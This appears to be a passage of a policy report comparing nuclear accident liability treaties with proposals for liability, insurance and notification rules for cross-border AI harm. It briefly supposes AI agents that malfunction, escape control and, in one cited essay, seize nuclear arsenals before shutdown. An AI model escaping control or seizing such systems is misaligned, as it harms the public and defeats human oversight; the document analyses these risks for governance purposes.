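After Chernobyl, Sweden, the United Kingdom and West Germany reserved the right to claim compensation from the Soviet Union. A West German government report, Bundesregierung (1986), had a section on the subject, but no state went further. A member of parliament later asked the British prime minister what compensation the country had received for its farmers and tourist businesses. The answer in Hansard was that nobody had paid anything and that the Soviet Union was not a party to the liability conventions.

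The prime minister's answer is the clearest official explanation, and lawyers had expected the lack of a treaty to be a problem from the start. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, published soon after the accident, specialists in international law thought the chances of recovering damages were slim, though the Kremlin might still pay something to improve its image. Without a treaty, the no-harm rule still applied, but no court could hear a claim under it without Soviet consent. This obstacle affected every country equally, so it can explain why none of them brought a claim.

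Proving a lack of due care was hard in May 1986 and much easier by September. In its report to the August meeting in Vienna, the Soviet government blamed the staff for putting the reactor into a forbidden operating state. The staff worked for the state, so a claimant could have used this account against the government.

Proving the damage would have been harder, because most of the losses abroad came from governments' own limits and advice, which differed widely from country to country. The West German government reported that its precautions were meant to keep doses low, that acute danger had never been close, and that it expected no detectable health effects. Soviet lawyers could have quoted this to argue that the losses came from excessive caution.

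Fear of setting a precedent may have kept governments from seeking damages from Moscow, since a country that won might later have to pay for an accident at one of its own plants. The evidence is circumstantial, because governments would hardly have announced such a motive. Sweden, the United Kingdom and West Germany all ran reactors. When the Greens asked how much compensation an accident close to the border would cost in neighbouring countries, the West German government declined to speculate.

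But Austria had no working nuclear power plant, having abandoned its only one before it started up, and Norway had no nuclear power plants. According to *Der Reaktorunfall von Tschernobyl*, a government report (Ditto, 2026), Austria and Scandinavia were among the worst-affected areas outside the Soviet Union. Neither Austria nor Norway brought a claim, so fear of setting a precedent cannot be the whole explanation.

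There is good evidence that claimants had little prospect of payment, but most of it comes from later years. The Soviet Union put its own costs from the accident at 9.2 billion roubles for 1986 to 1989, according to the Bundesregierung's *Folgen der Reaktorkatastrophe von Tschernobyl* (1990). By then West Germany was giving the Soviet Union help, including measuring vehicles, medical treatment for ten patients and a plant for removing radioactivity from whey. In 1995 the G7 countries and the European Commission promised Ukraine about $500 million in grants as part of a deal to close Chernobyl. By 1996 the British government had spent over £16 million on Chernobyl projects and energy reform in Ukraine, more than the £13 million of direct costs in Britain. This helps to explain why nobody revived the claims after 1990, but in 1986 the Soviet Union was still a superpower that could have paid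 a modest sum.

A claim against the Soviet Union could also have damaged cooperation that governments valued more than compensation. They needed its account of the accident and its signature on the notification treaty, and they had both by the end of September 1986. West Germany had a particular interest in this cooperation because its chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had proposed the special IAEA conference that adopted the treaty.

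No private victim abroad is known to have recovered anything from the Soviet Union either. A resident of Austria sued it in the Austrian courts for injury to health. The case raised the questions of whether Soviet property in Austria, such as the embassy and a cultural institute, gave those courts jurisdiction, and whether a trial in the Soviet Union would be biased.

### Bikini and Cosmos 954

Governments have sometimes paid for radioactive damage abroad without accepting liability. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was far larger than expected, and radioactive ash fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members became ill, and the radio operator died that September. The Japanese authorities also destroyed contaminated tuna from other boats, and the fish market slumped. In January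 1955 the United States gave Japan $2 million as a voluntary payment, "without reference to the question of legal liability", and Japan accepted it as a full settlement.

In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed just over C$6 million under a 1972 treaty that makes a state liable, without proof of fault, for damage its space objects cause on the ground. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The settlement contained no admission of liability.

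The Soviet Union had paid Canada for radioactive contamination only five years before Chernobyl. But Canada had a treaty, and even so it recovered only half of its claim after three years. The United States had political reasons to pay Japan in 1955, since public anger there threatened an important alliance. In both cases, the payer was dealing with one government over a limited sum, whereas a Soviet payment to Sweden in 1986 would have invited claims from most of Europe.

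### Fukushima

Victims of Fukushima were much better placed to get compensation than victims of Chernobyl, because Japan was richer than the Soviet Union and its law made the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without fault and without limit. The law exempts operators after exceptionally severe natural disasters, but the government did not apply the exemption to TEPCO, despite the scale of the earthquake and tsunami.

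The law required TEPCO to hold financial security of ¥120 billion for the plant. Private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state paid this sum under a separate indemnity agreement. It was soon clear that far more money would be needed. TEPCO could not have raised it alone, and if the company had gone bankrupt, victims would have had to compete with its other creditors.

In September 2011 the Japanese government set up a public body to fund TEPCO's compensation payments as claims came due. TEPCO and the country's other nuclear companies repay the money through yearly contributions over several decades, and the state bears the interest, so the funding works much like an interest-free loan. By the end of 2023 the government had raised the ceiling on this funding from ¥5 trillion to more than ¥15 trillion. It also took a controlling stake in TEPCO in 2012.

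Official guidelines set out which losses TEPCO had to pay for, and a mediation centre handled disputes, so most victims never had to go to court. Evacuees received ¥100,000 a month for mental distress, on top of payments for lost homes and income. Farmers and hotels could also claim for business lost to fear of contamination, even if their products were clean. Currie (2006), in *The Problems and Gaps in the Nuclear Liability Conventions*, calls such losses "rumor damage" and expects that the treaties will often leave them uncompensated.

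By February 2021 the Japanese government had committed more than $76 billion to settle Fukushima claims. TEPCO's payments had passed ¥10 trillion by the end of 2023. The IAEA's expert group on liability looked for victims who had gone without proper compensation because of a gap in Japanese law and found none.

Liu and colleagues argue that unlimited liability prolonged compensation and delayed the nuclear industry's recovery, which they think shows the advantages of the treaty approach. But a cap would have shortened the process mainly by leaving most of the damage uncompensated or by shifting the cost to the state. There is also little sign that unlimited liability alone ruins the industry. West Germany removed its cap in August 1985, and its government reported a year later that electricity prices had not risen as a result.

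Foreigners fared less well when they sued outside Japan. Claimants brought five lawsuits in American federal courts against TEPCO and suppliers to the plant. The claimants included sailors from the aircraft carrier USS Ronald Reagan, who said radiation had made them ill during relief work off the Japanese coast, and Japanese citizens with no connection to the United States. No nuclear liability treaty then linked the two countries, so American judges did not have to leave the cases to Japan or accept that only the operator could be liable.

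The US courts dismissed the last two suits on 20 May 2021. One important reason was that Japanese law did not cap TEPCO's liability, so the defendants could argue that Japan's courts were a suitable place to claim. That argument would have been much weaker if Japan had limited TEPCO's liability to its ¥120 billion of security. Japan and the United States now both belong to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, so victims of a new accident in Japan would have to sue there from the start.

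Most of the fallout from Fukushima blew over the Pacific, and Japan's neighbours suffered little direct damage. The accident therefore tested how a rich state compensates its own people. If the wind had carried the contamination to South Korea or Russia, their governments would have faced much the same legal problem as Sweden in 1986, because Japan had no liability treaty with either.

### How far the losses exceeded the limits

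The table compares losses from both accidents with the sums that treaties or national law guaranteed. Some of these sums are minimums, and the amounts come from different years, so the multiples are approximate.

| Loss | Amount | Compared with | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| West German payments by 16 June 1986 | DM 38.7 million | Original Paris Convention maximum, SDR 15 million (DM 39 million) | About equal |
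| German payments by 2010 | €238 million (DM 465 million) | The same maximum | 12 |
| Soviet costs, 1986–89 | 9.2 billion roubles (about $14 billion at the official rate) | Original Vienna Convention minimum (about $50 million at 1986 gold prices) | 280 |
| TEPCO's payments by the end of 2023 | More than ¥10 trillion | Security held for the plant, ¥120 billion | More than 80 |
| Japanese commitments by February 2021 | $76 billion | Revised Paris minimum, €700 million | 90 |
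| The same | $76 billion | Revised Paris and Brussels money together, €1.5 billion | 40 |
| The same | $76 billion | Convention on Supplementary Compensation minimum, SDR 300 million | 180 |

In seven weeks, a country about a thousand kilometres from the reactor had spent as much as the original Paris Convention would have required an operator to pay for the whole accident. The multiple for Soviet costs is the least certain, because the official exchange rate greatly overvalued the rouble. Even at a tenth of that rate, the costs would be 28 times the Vienna minimum.

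The Soviet figure also covers only the first years. According to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports, Belarus spent 22.3 per cent of its national budget on Chernobyl in 1991 and still 6.1 per cent in 2002. Belarus estimates its total losses over thirty years at $235 billion, about 130 times the maximum of €1.5 billion available today under the Paris and Brussels conventions. That estimate includes lost opportunities, such as farmland out of use and a cancelled nuclear programme, which no court would compensate in full.

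The American system comes closest to the scale of Fukushima, but its maximum of about $16.3 billion would have covered only roughly a fifth of the Japanese commitments. Suttenberg (2016), in *Who Pays?*, judges the conventions workable for accidents that cause less than about $1 billion in cross-border environmental damage. Above that, he thinks a neighbouring government would have to bring a claim against the state where the accident happened. He expects that government to have a good case but to face years of complicated litigation.

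Germany's losses from Chernobyl, €238 million, were well under Suttenberg's threshold and about a third of the revised Paris minimum of €700 million. But German farmers would have had to share that minimum with the victims in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. If the courts had accepted the Soviet costs of about $14 billion and divided the €700 million in proportion to losses, claimants would have received about 6 per cent of their losses, and Germany would have recovered some €14 million.

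## Liability and insurance for cross-border AI harm

No treaty settles who must pay when an AI system developed in one country harms people in another. In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, told the Financial Times that governments should force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance. Compulsory insurance is one of six rules in the nuclear treaties, and it depends on the other five. An insurer has to know whose liability it is covering, what victims must prove, how much compensation could be owed, how long victims have to sue, and in which courts.

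### Liability without fault

Someone who sues an AI company for negligence has to show that it was careless, which usually means getting hold of its internal records. American law drops that requirement for abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that put others at great risk even when people take care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and argues that developers should pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

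Cristian Trout, an American researcher on insurance and AI, would apply strict liability more narrowly. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reserves it for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law could identify them by the amount of damage, a particular technical failure, the type of threat (such as help with biological weapons) or the target (such as a power grid). This restriction makes sense because strict liability for every wrong answer from a chatbot would cover millions of small disputes. A person who follows a chatbot's bad advice also takes part in the risk, unlike a company whose computers are wrecked by a stray agent.

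Existing negligence law could help hold AI companies liable for harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts ask what was reasonable, not only what was customary. In a 1932 case, judges faulted a tugboat's lack of a working radio, although tugs commonly went without one. Voluntary AI safety standards could serve as evidence of reasonable practice in the same way. But the victim would still need the company's records, and both sides would argue about what is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

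### Who is the operator?

A reactor has one designated operator. With an AI product, control over the risk may be divided among a developer that trains the model, a cloud company that hosts it, a business that builds an agent on it, and a customer who gives the agent its instructions.

Trout would channel all liability to the developer. Economic studies of liability tend to find that developers can prevent harm most cheaply, and that users have less influence as systems become more autonomous. Exclusive liability also reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money, as it does for nuclear plants.

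In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a London School of Economics study of cross-border AI harm, Tran (2026) describes choosing a single liable party as "bordering on the practically infeasible". Nuclear operators are large companies, but many businesses that deploy AI are small, especially in poorer countries, and could not pay for a major accident. Each party's contribution to the harm is also hard to trace.

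The point about small firms is a good reason not to channel liability to deployers, but a much weaker reason not to channel it to frontier developers, who are few and mostly rich. Channelling also makes it less important to trace each company's contribution, because the law names in advance who must pay. Tran's objection about fairness is harder to answer, because a developer might have to pay for the mistakes of a customer who switched off the developer's safeguards.

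Giving AI developers a wider right of recourse than nuclear operators have could solve much of that problem. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, that exclusive liability normally determines only whom victims may sue. An AI treaty could let the developer recover from any company that removed a safeguard or ignored a warning. Contracts already move some liability between companies. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic, before selling shares to the public in 2026, disclosed that it had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

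Models with public weights are harder to fit into the nuclear template. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's Llama models. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled. Meta cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people run. If publishers kept all the liability, few companies with money to lose would publish strong models, but if liability passed to whoever ran the model, victims might face an anonymous user or a bankrupt start-up.

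Under the Paris Convention, the sender of nuclear material in transit remains liable until another operator takes over, normally on terms fixed in a written contract. A similar rule for AI could help by keeping the publisher of a model's weights liable until an insured company accepted responsibility. Liability would not pass to a person who downloaded the weights from a website. Victims would always have someone to sue, but free publication of the strongest models would probably stop. Governments would have to decide whether to accept that loss, and could limit it by applying the rule only to frontier models.

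### One accident or a thousand

Tran expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident. The nuclear conventions treat a series of occurrences with the same origin as one accident, and a liability cap applies to each accident. For AI, this rule could decide how much victims get. A flaw in one model might cost 1,000 businesses $5 million each over a year. If a court finds a single accident and the cap is $700 million, the businesses recover 14 per cent of their losses. If it finds 1,000 accidents, each claim is well below the cap and the developer owes the full $5 billion.

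Such cases are likely because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers face the same question when they write policies, and the report advises them to specify which shared cause makes separate losses count as one.

### Proving the cause

Radiation leaves a physical trail from the reactor to the contaminated field, but harm from an AI model may reach its victim through the actions of several people. A criminal might use a model to find a weakness in some software and help write an attack, and a hospital that had failed to update its systems might then lose its patient records. The criminal, the hospital and the software supplier could each have prevented the harm.

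The nuclear treaties hold the operator liable even when saboteurs or terrorists cause the accident. Kierans and colleagues draw on the liability of nuclear operators who fail to secure their plants to argue that AI companies should remain responsible when others misuse their systems. A court could apply such a rule only if someone knew that a model was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, observe that the victim of an attack with AI-written software may never learn that AI was used.

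In a short essay on insurance, Reddy concludes that AI liability would need legal presumptions about cause, and transparency rules so that investigators can reconstruct events. For example, if a victim shows that the attacker used a particular model and that the model could perform a necessary step, the law could require the developer to show that the attack would have succeeded anyway. The EU has moved in this direction with a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In technically complex cases, a court may presume the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

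Accidents caused by agents should be easier to investigate if companies keep the logs. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators rerun the same instructions on the model without the deployer's software. If the model makes the same mistake, the developer is probably at fault. If not, investigators can check the deployer's instructions, its extra training data and the documents the agent consulted. Evidence can still disappear if a web page that misled the agent has changed or the developer has deactivated the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

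### Courts and deadlines

Under the nuclear treaties, the courts of the country where the accident happened hear all the claims. An AI accident could be said to have happened where the developer trained the model, where the server was running or where the damage occurred. If an AI treaty chose the developer's home country, most claims would go to American or Chinese courts. If it chose the place of damage, one flaw could lead to cases in fifty countries with different laws and, as Tran notes, very unequal courts.

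The nuclear treaties need a single court mainly because victims share a capped sum. If AI developers had to pay every valid claim in full, victims could sue in their own countries, and governments would only have to promise to enforce one another's judgments.

Time limits on claims can be shorter for AI harm than for radiation, which may cause cancer decades later. Most damage by AI agents appears within days or weeks, and the evidence does not last long. A deadline of a few years would be reasonable if developers had to keep the logs and a copy of the model until then. Hidden flaws in AI-written software would need a longer deadline. Tran also lists slow harms such as bias and the erosion of cultures, but a longer deadline would not help with these, because no court could determine how much of the loss each developer caused.

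### Whether to cap liability

Trout supports a cap because premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be unaffordable without one. Bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, so a cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would be better than the current situation. Trout suggests that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful.

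Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright dispute with authors. That is nearly twice the minimum liability under the Paris convention and not far below the total that all three layers of the Brussels convention provide for a reactor accident. A cap at the nuclear level would therefore reduce what the largest developers owe and give victims little in return.

People who favour unlimited liability object that, under a cap, a developer has no financial reason to prevent damage above it. Trout replies that the developer would already be bankrupt by then, but this is less persuasive for companies rich enough to pay tens of billions. The main argument for a cap is that insurers can bear only so much, and limiting the insurance policy is enough to address this. Germany already combines unlimited liability for its nuclear plants with a fixed amount of compulsory financial security.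 Under the same arrangement for AI, insurers would know the most they could lose, and the developer would still be liable for the rest.

### Insurers pull back

Insurers have so far offered much less than this. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though the figures were in dispute. OpenAI had by then raised $60 billion from investors. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves, according to EconoFact.

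Ordinary businesses are losing cover too. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Tech Policy Press) reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. In August, insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk, according to Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked their policies, according to Lucas (2026), *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

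Much of the remaining cover is accidental. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that policies neither included nor excluded it and insurers had not charged for it. They fear a repeat of 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks and some building projects and flights stopped until governments stepped in. Anthropic warned in its 2026 share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

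The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require developers to insure against harm to others. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that focused on liability, and SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. The EU abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in early 2025. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four measures to build an American market for AI insurance. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* recommends a state scheme modelled on Price-Anderson.

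### Pricing a loss with no history

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on the insurance scholar Berliner's 1982 criteria for insurability. Losses should be random, and the largest possible loss should be bounded. The insurer should be able to estimate the losses and should know roughly as much about the risk as the customer does, and the premium has to be affordable. An AI catastrophe fails most of these criteria because there is no record of past losses, the developer knows far more than the insurer, and one flaw can affect thousands of customers at once.

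Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do little for AI safety, based on insurers' record with cyberattacks. Victims kept most attacks secret, so insurers had poor data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details and set premiums mainly by a company's revenue or industry, so customers saved little on premiums by improving their security. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Some lawyers provided by insurers to oversee investigations kept findings off the record in case of a lawsuit.

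Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that nuclear insurers, like AI insurers, began with almost no data. By the 1970s they estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year of operation, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. AI systems are also much cheaper to test than reactors, because an insurer can pay experts to attack a running system. Even crude premiums that rise with the scale of a company's activity would make expansion more costly.

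Trout proposes that frontier AI developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Failing that, Trout would have governments require insurers to cover developers through a joint pool. Because a pool has no competitors, it can inspect its customers strictly without losing them. American nuclear operators belong to a mutual that requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of its two top executives.

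Trout now works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, although this research predates the job. The nuclear evidence is still the best available, and it answers much of the criticism from Schwarcz and Wolff, who studied competing insurers with thousands of customers. A pool covering about ten developers could afford specialists for each one. But reactor designs stayed fairly stable for decades, whereas a risk estimate for last year's AI model may be of little use for the next. Trout and colleagues accept that records of past losses will always lag behind, so they would base prices on repeated tests.

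### Five billion dollars of damage in three countries

Suppose an American developer trains a model, and a German software company uses it to build agents that manage orders and records for clinics and shops. A flaw from the model's training makes the agents delete records and cancel deliveries, including deliveries of medicine. The damage is $1 billion in the United States, $3 billion in Germany and $1 billion in Kenya. In each country, a fifth of the damage is injury and property damage, and the rest is lost income. The developer can pay, but the German company has almost no assets.

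Under present law, victims in Germany can sue the American developer in German courts because the damage happened there. The new product liability rules would not require individuals to prove fault for injuries or damage to private property. Businesses cannot use those rules, and German law generally does not compensate negligently caused loss of income unless it follows from injury or property damage. Most American states have a similar rule. That leaves shops with a contract claim against the German company, which cannot pay.

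Kenyan victims could sue at home, but they would have to enforce the judgment in the United States, where the developer could argue that the Kenyan court had no authority over it. If they sued in the United States instead, a judge might send them back to Kenya, as American courts sent the Fukushima claimants to Japan. So at best, victims in the three countries recover the $1 billion of injury and property damage. Claimants who cannot prove the cause or who run out of money for lawyers recover nothing.

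If all three countries had joined a Paris-style treaty, the developer would be strictly and exclusively liable for up to $700 million, which all victims would share in proportion to their losses. If the United States and Germany also belonged to a supplementary fund, it would provide up to another $800 million of public money for their own victims. The result would depend on whether the treaty counts lost income as damage.

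| Country | Loss | Present law, if every eligible claim succeeds | Treaty without lost income | Treaty with lost income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $340 million |
| Germany | $3 billion | $600 million | $600 million | $1,020 million |
| Kenya | $1 billion | $200 million | $140 million | $140 million |
| All three | $5 billion | $1,000 million | $940 million | $1,500 million |

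If the treaty counts only injury and property damage, victims get slightly less than the most they could get under present law, but they are much more certain to get it because they don't have to prove fault. If it also counts lost income, taxpayers contribute $800 million, which is more than the company whose model caused the accident pays. Kenyans receive $140 million in both cases. They would probably have to claim it in an American court, though their government could sue on their behalf if the treaty copied the provision of the revised Paris Convention that allows this.

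The low cap is the biggest obstacle to compensation in this example, because the developer could have paid everyone. With Trout's cap of around $200 billion, strict liability and a definition of damage that included lost income, all three countries would recover the full $5 billion. Treaty drafters would help victims far more by copying the nuclear rules on fault and channelling but not the nuclear caps.

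### Losses that no fund can cover

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, but not with losses above roughly $50 billion. They estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States, and an engineered pandemic could be worse. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives it no reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

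Developers could cover one another to some extent. An article in the online magazine Lawfare proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for, as American insurers are for the unpaid claims of failed competitors. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, much as the owners of American reactors do. But a disaster large enough to ruin one developer would probably also make the others worth much less.

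Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how a developer would issue one. Investors pay into a separate legal entity, which holds the money as collateral, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined disaster occurs, investors lose some or all of the money, which goes towards the claims even if the developer is bankrupt. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover for a licence. However, tying up all the money in advance is expensive, and these bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber insurance market.

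Governments can pay beyond that, as the American government may for reactor accidents. But no payment is possible if an AI system kills everyone or destroys the institutions that would pay. Insurers have no reason to charge for a risk if they would never have to settle the claim, so even an accurate premium leaves out the worst outcomes. Insurance can still help indirectly, because the inspections and safeguards that an insurer demands to prevent a $10 billion accident with an escaped agent may also prevent something worse.

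Weil would use punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, to make developers pay for the risk of larger disasters. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which nobody could pay, and a 1 in 100 chance of a similar but smaller accident costing $100 million. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. Since the smaller accident happens only one time in a hundred, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages when it does happen to make the developer bear that expected cost.

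The award would be a thousand times the actual loss, and the US Supreme Court has held that few awards of ten times the loss or more are constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises this problem and adds that juries would have to guess at probabilities, and that companies might find good lawyers a better investment than safety. Many near misses would also never reach a court. *Foom Liability*, an online essay, imagines an AI that gains apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before it is shut down, with no clear harm to innocent people, and it is hard to say what damages a court should award for that.

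Trout proposes that the government collect the expected cost in advance by charging developers a fee for each large training run, whether or not an accident follows. In this example, the fee would be $1 billion. It would depend on the computing power used and on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict how the others would answer, and would earn more for giving an answer that was more common than the group had predicted. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to answer honestly then do best by answering honestly too. Officials could leave out a developer's own answers when they set its fee. The money would pay for safety research.

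The fee has a clear advantage over damages, because the developer pays while it still exists and can change its plans. Its weakness is that it depends on the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If they put that chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the fee rises to $10 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it falls to $100 million. The survey rewards answers for how they compare with other experts' answers, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

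A fee also protects other countries only if it applies to the developers that endanger them. *Foom Liability* warns that some countries would tolerate sham insurers that could never pay. Shipping rules offer a partial solution. Under the 1992 oil pollution treaty, tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil need proof of insurance to enter a member state's ports, whatever flag they fly. Governments could similarly admit a frontier model to their markets only if its developer had approved insurance or had paid the fee. This rule would apply to companies that want foreign customers, but not to a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use.

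Even a well-calculated fee lets any company that can afford it go ahead. That may be acceptable for a loss of $50 billion, because society can recover and the fee reflects the cost. To prevent a disaster with no survivors, governments would also need the power to forbid or stop a training run. Trout does not intend either scheme to replace regulation.

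## Why states accepted the nuclear conventions, and whether they would do so for AI

Governments agreed on who would pay for a nuclear accident 25 years before they agreed to warn one another of one. The nuclear industry could hardly start without an agreement on liability. In 1957 a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission put the property damage from the worst reactor accident at up to $7 billion, while private insurers could offer about $60 million of cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year to address the gap. In Western Europe, one accident could also have led to lawsuits in several countries under different laws, so governments there needed a treaty. The preamble of the Paris Convention commits them to fair compensation and to not hindering the development of nuclear energy.

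No company needed governments to have a duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents. A warning helps neighbouring countries but embarrasses the government that sends it. Governments left the IAEA's 1985 reporting guidelines voluntary until the Chernobyl accident.

### The bargain of 1986

The IAEA's board decided on 21 May 1986 to call a drafting meeting. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on the notification and assistance treaties by consensus. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) includes the minutes of the meeting's last afternoon. The evening before, the experts still had not agreed on which accidents the notification treaty would cover.

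The dispute was over whether to cover weapons accidents. China, France and Sweden favoured covering every nuclear accident with serious effects abroad, whatever its origin. Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one, on grounds of national security. On the last day the chairman, the Dutch ambassador van Gorkom, consulted the nuclear-weapon states and returned with article 3, which makes reports of weapons accidents voluntary. The American expert called this a major concession, although a voluntary provision gave the other governments little. The Americans did not insist on excluding everything military, and their expert described wide support for covering all reactors and fuel plants, whatever their use.

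The Soviet Union probably had the most to gain from signing. It had lost its neighbours' trust by staying silent, and a treaty allowed it to present its new openness as a commitment. According to an IAEA record of the September session that adopted the treaties, one delegate complained that the late information had made it harder for other governments to protect people, then acknowledged the "copious information" that Soviet experts had supplied in August.

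Other governments wanted to save nuclear power. Italy's expert told the drafting meeting that his government would find it difficult and inadvisable to keep developing it without public support. Another delegate spoke in September of a "near-fatal blow" to nuclear energy, according to the IAEA, and Hungary's delegate called it a vital source of power, according to another IAEA record. Austria, whose voters had rejected nuclear power in 1978, signed the same text for the opposite reason. Its foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, said it was time to leave nuclear energy behind and that governments needed maximum safety in the meantime, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987).

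It also required little of them. A party had to name a contact point and send a message after a serious accident, which the American expert said his government would do anyway. The French expert added that a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that could endanger its national security. The Swedish expert described the terms as rather general and expected neighbouring countries to agree on exact trigger levels.

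More demanding ideas failed or were delayed. Opponents of Italy's proposal for a wider reporting duty said it went beyond the experts' mandate. Jankowitsch asked for IAEA safety inspections of power plants, a say for neighbouring countries in plans for new plants, and better law on foreign damage claims, calling the existing law very inadequate. The safety treaty took eight years, and the higher Paris compensation did not take effect until 2022. By contrast, some 60 states signed the notification treaty within months, according to the United Nations.

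### Testing the conditions against frontier AI

| Condition in 1986 | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Can governments create it? |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster felt in many countries | Break-ins with no injuries and limited losses | No |
| A few hundred large, known sites | About ten main developers, but models can run anywhere | Partly, by registering developers |
| Fallout that neighbours could measure | Evidence mostly in the developer's logs | Partly, through rules on logs and tracing |
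| Weapons separate from power reactors | One model can serve both uses | Partly, by excluding military operations but not accidents |
| Operators under a national regulator | Private developers, few rules on testing | Yes, by national law |
| Rivals with a shared fear of accidents | US-China competition, with some shared fears | For warnings, probably |
| An agency able to relay reports | None with that task | Yes |

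The shock of Chernobyl is the hardest factor to replace. OpenAI's agents injured nobody in July 2026, and the political response was modest: a proposed alert channel between Washington and Beijing, and voluntary pledges by companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, several of which note that governments share no view of AI risk like the one that formed after the bombing of Hiroshima. A worse accident could change that quickly, and having a good draft ready would then matter. In 1986, experts could finish drafting the nuclear conventions in four weeks partly because the IAEA had already worked out what a warning should contain.

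Governments would have far fewer frontier AI companies to track than the roughly 400 power reactors that existed in 1986. But a reactor stays where it was built, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on rented computers in another country. Some of the works in Hatz's review therefore propose controls on advanced chips, which are physical goods that few companies make. One of them, by Baker, argues that checks on chips could make an AI treaty about as verifiable as nuclear arms control has been. Sastry and colleagues support controls on computing power but accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a model's weights could undermine the controls. A duty to notify does not need chip controls, since a register of developers would tell governments whom to ask.

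An AI accident leaves no fallout, which makes it harder for neighbours to detect and may make governments less willing to sign a convention. In 1986 the Soviet leadership had just learned that it could not hide a large radioactive release, so it gave up little by promising to report the next one. A government whose company loses control of an agent may expect to keep the incident secret if no victim traces the attack. Its promise to report is therefore worth more to other states, but it also gives up more by making it. Rules on logs and on reports from hosting companies would reduce the temptation to hide incidents, and national parliaments could pass them before any treaty exists.

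Separating civil from military AI is harder than leaving warheads out of a nuclear convention. Hatz cites Hickey's argument, drawn from a 1987 missile treaty, that inspectors need technical means of telling permitted systems from restricted ones, and no such means exists for a general-purpose model. Diplomats are meanwhile treating civil and military AI separately. Vestner and Cleobury (2026) report in *AI in the Military Domain* that United Nations discussions now include a new forum on military uses.

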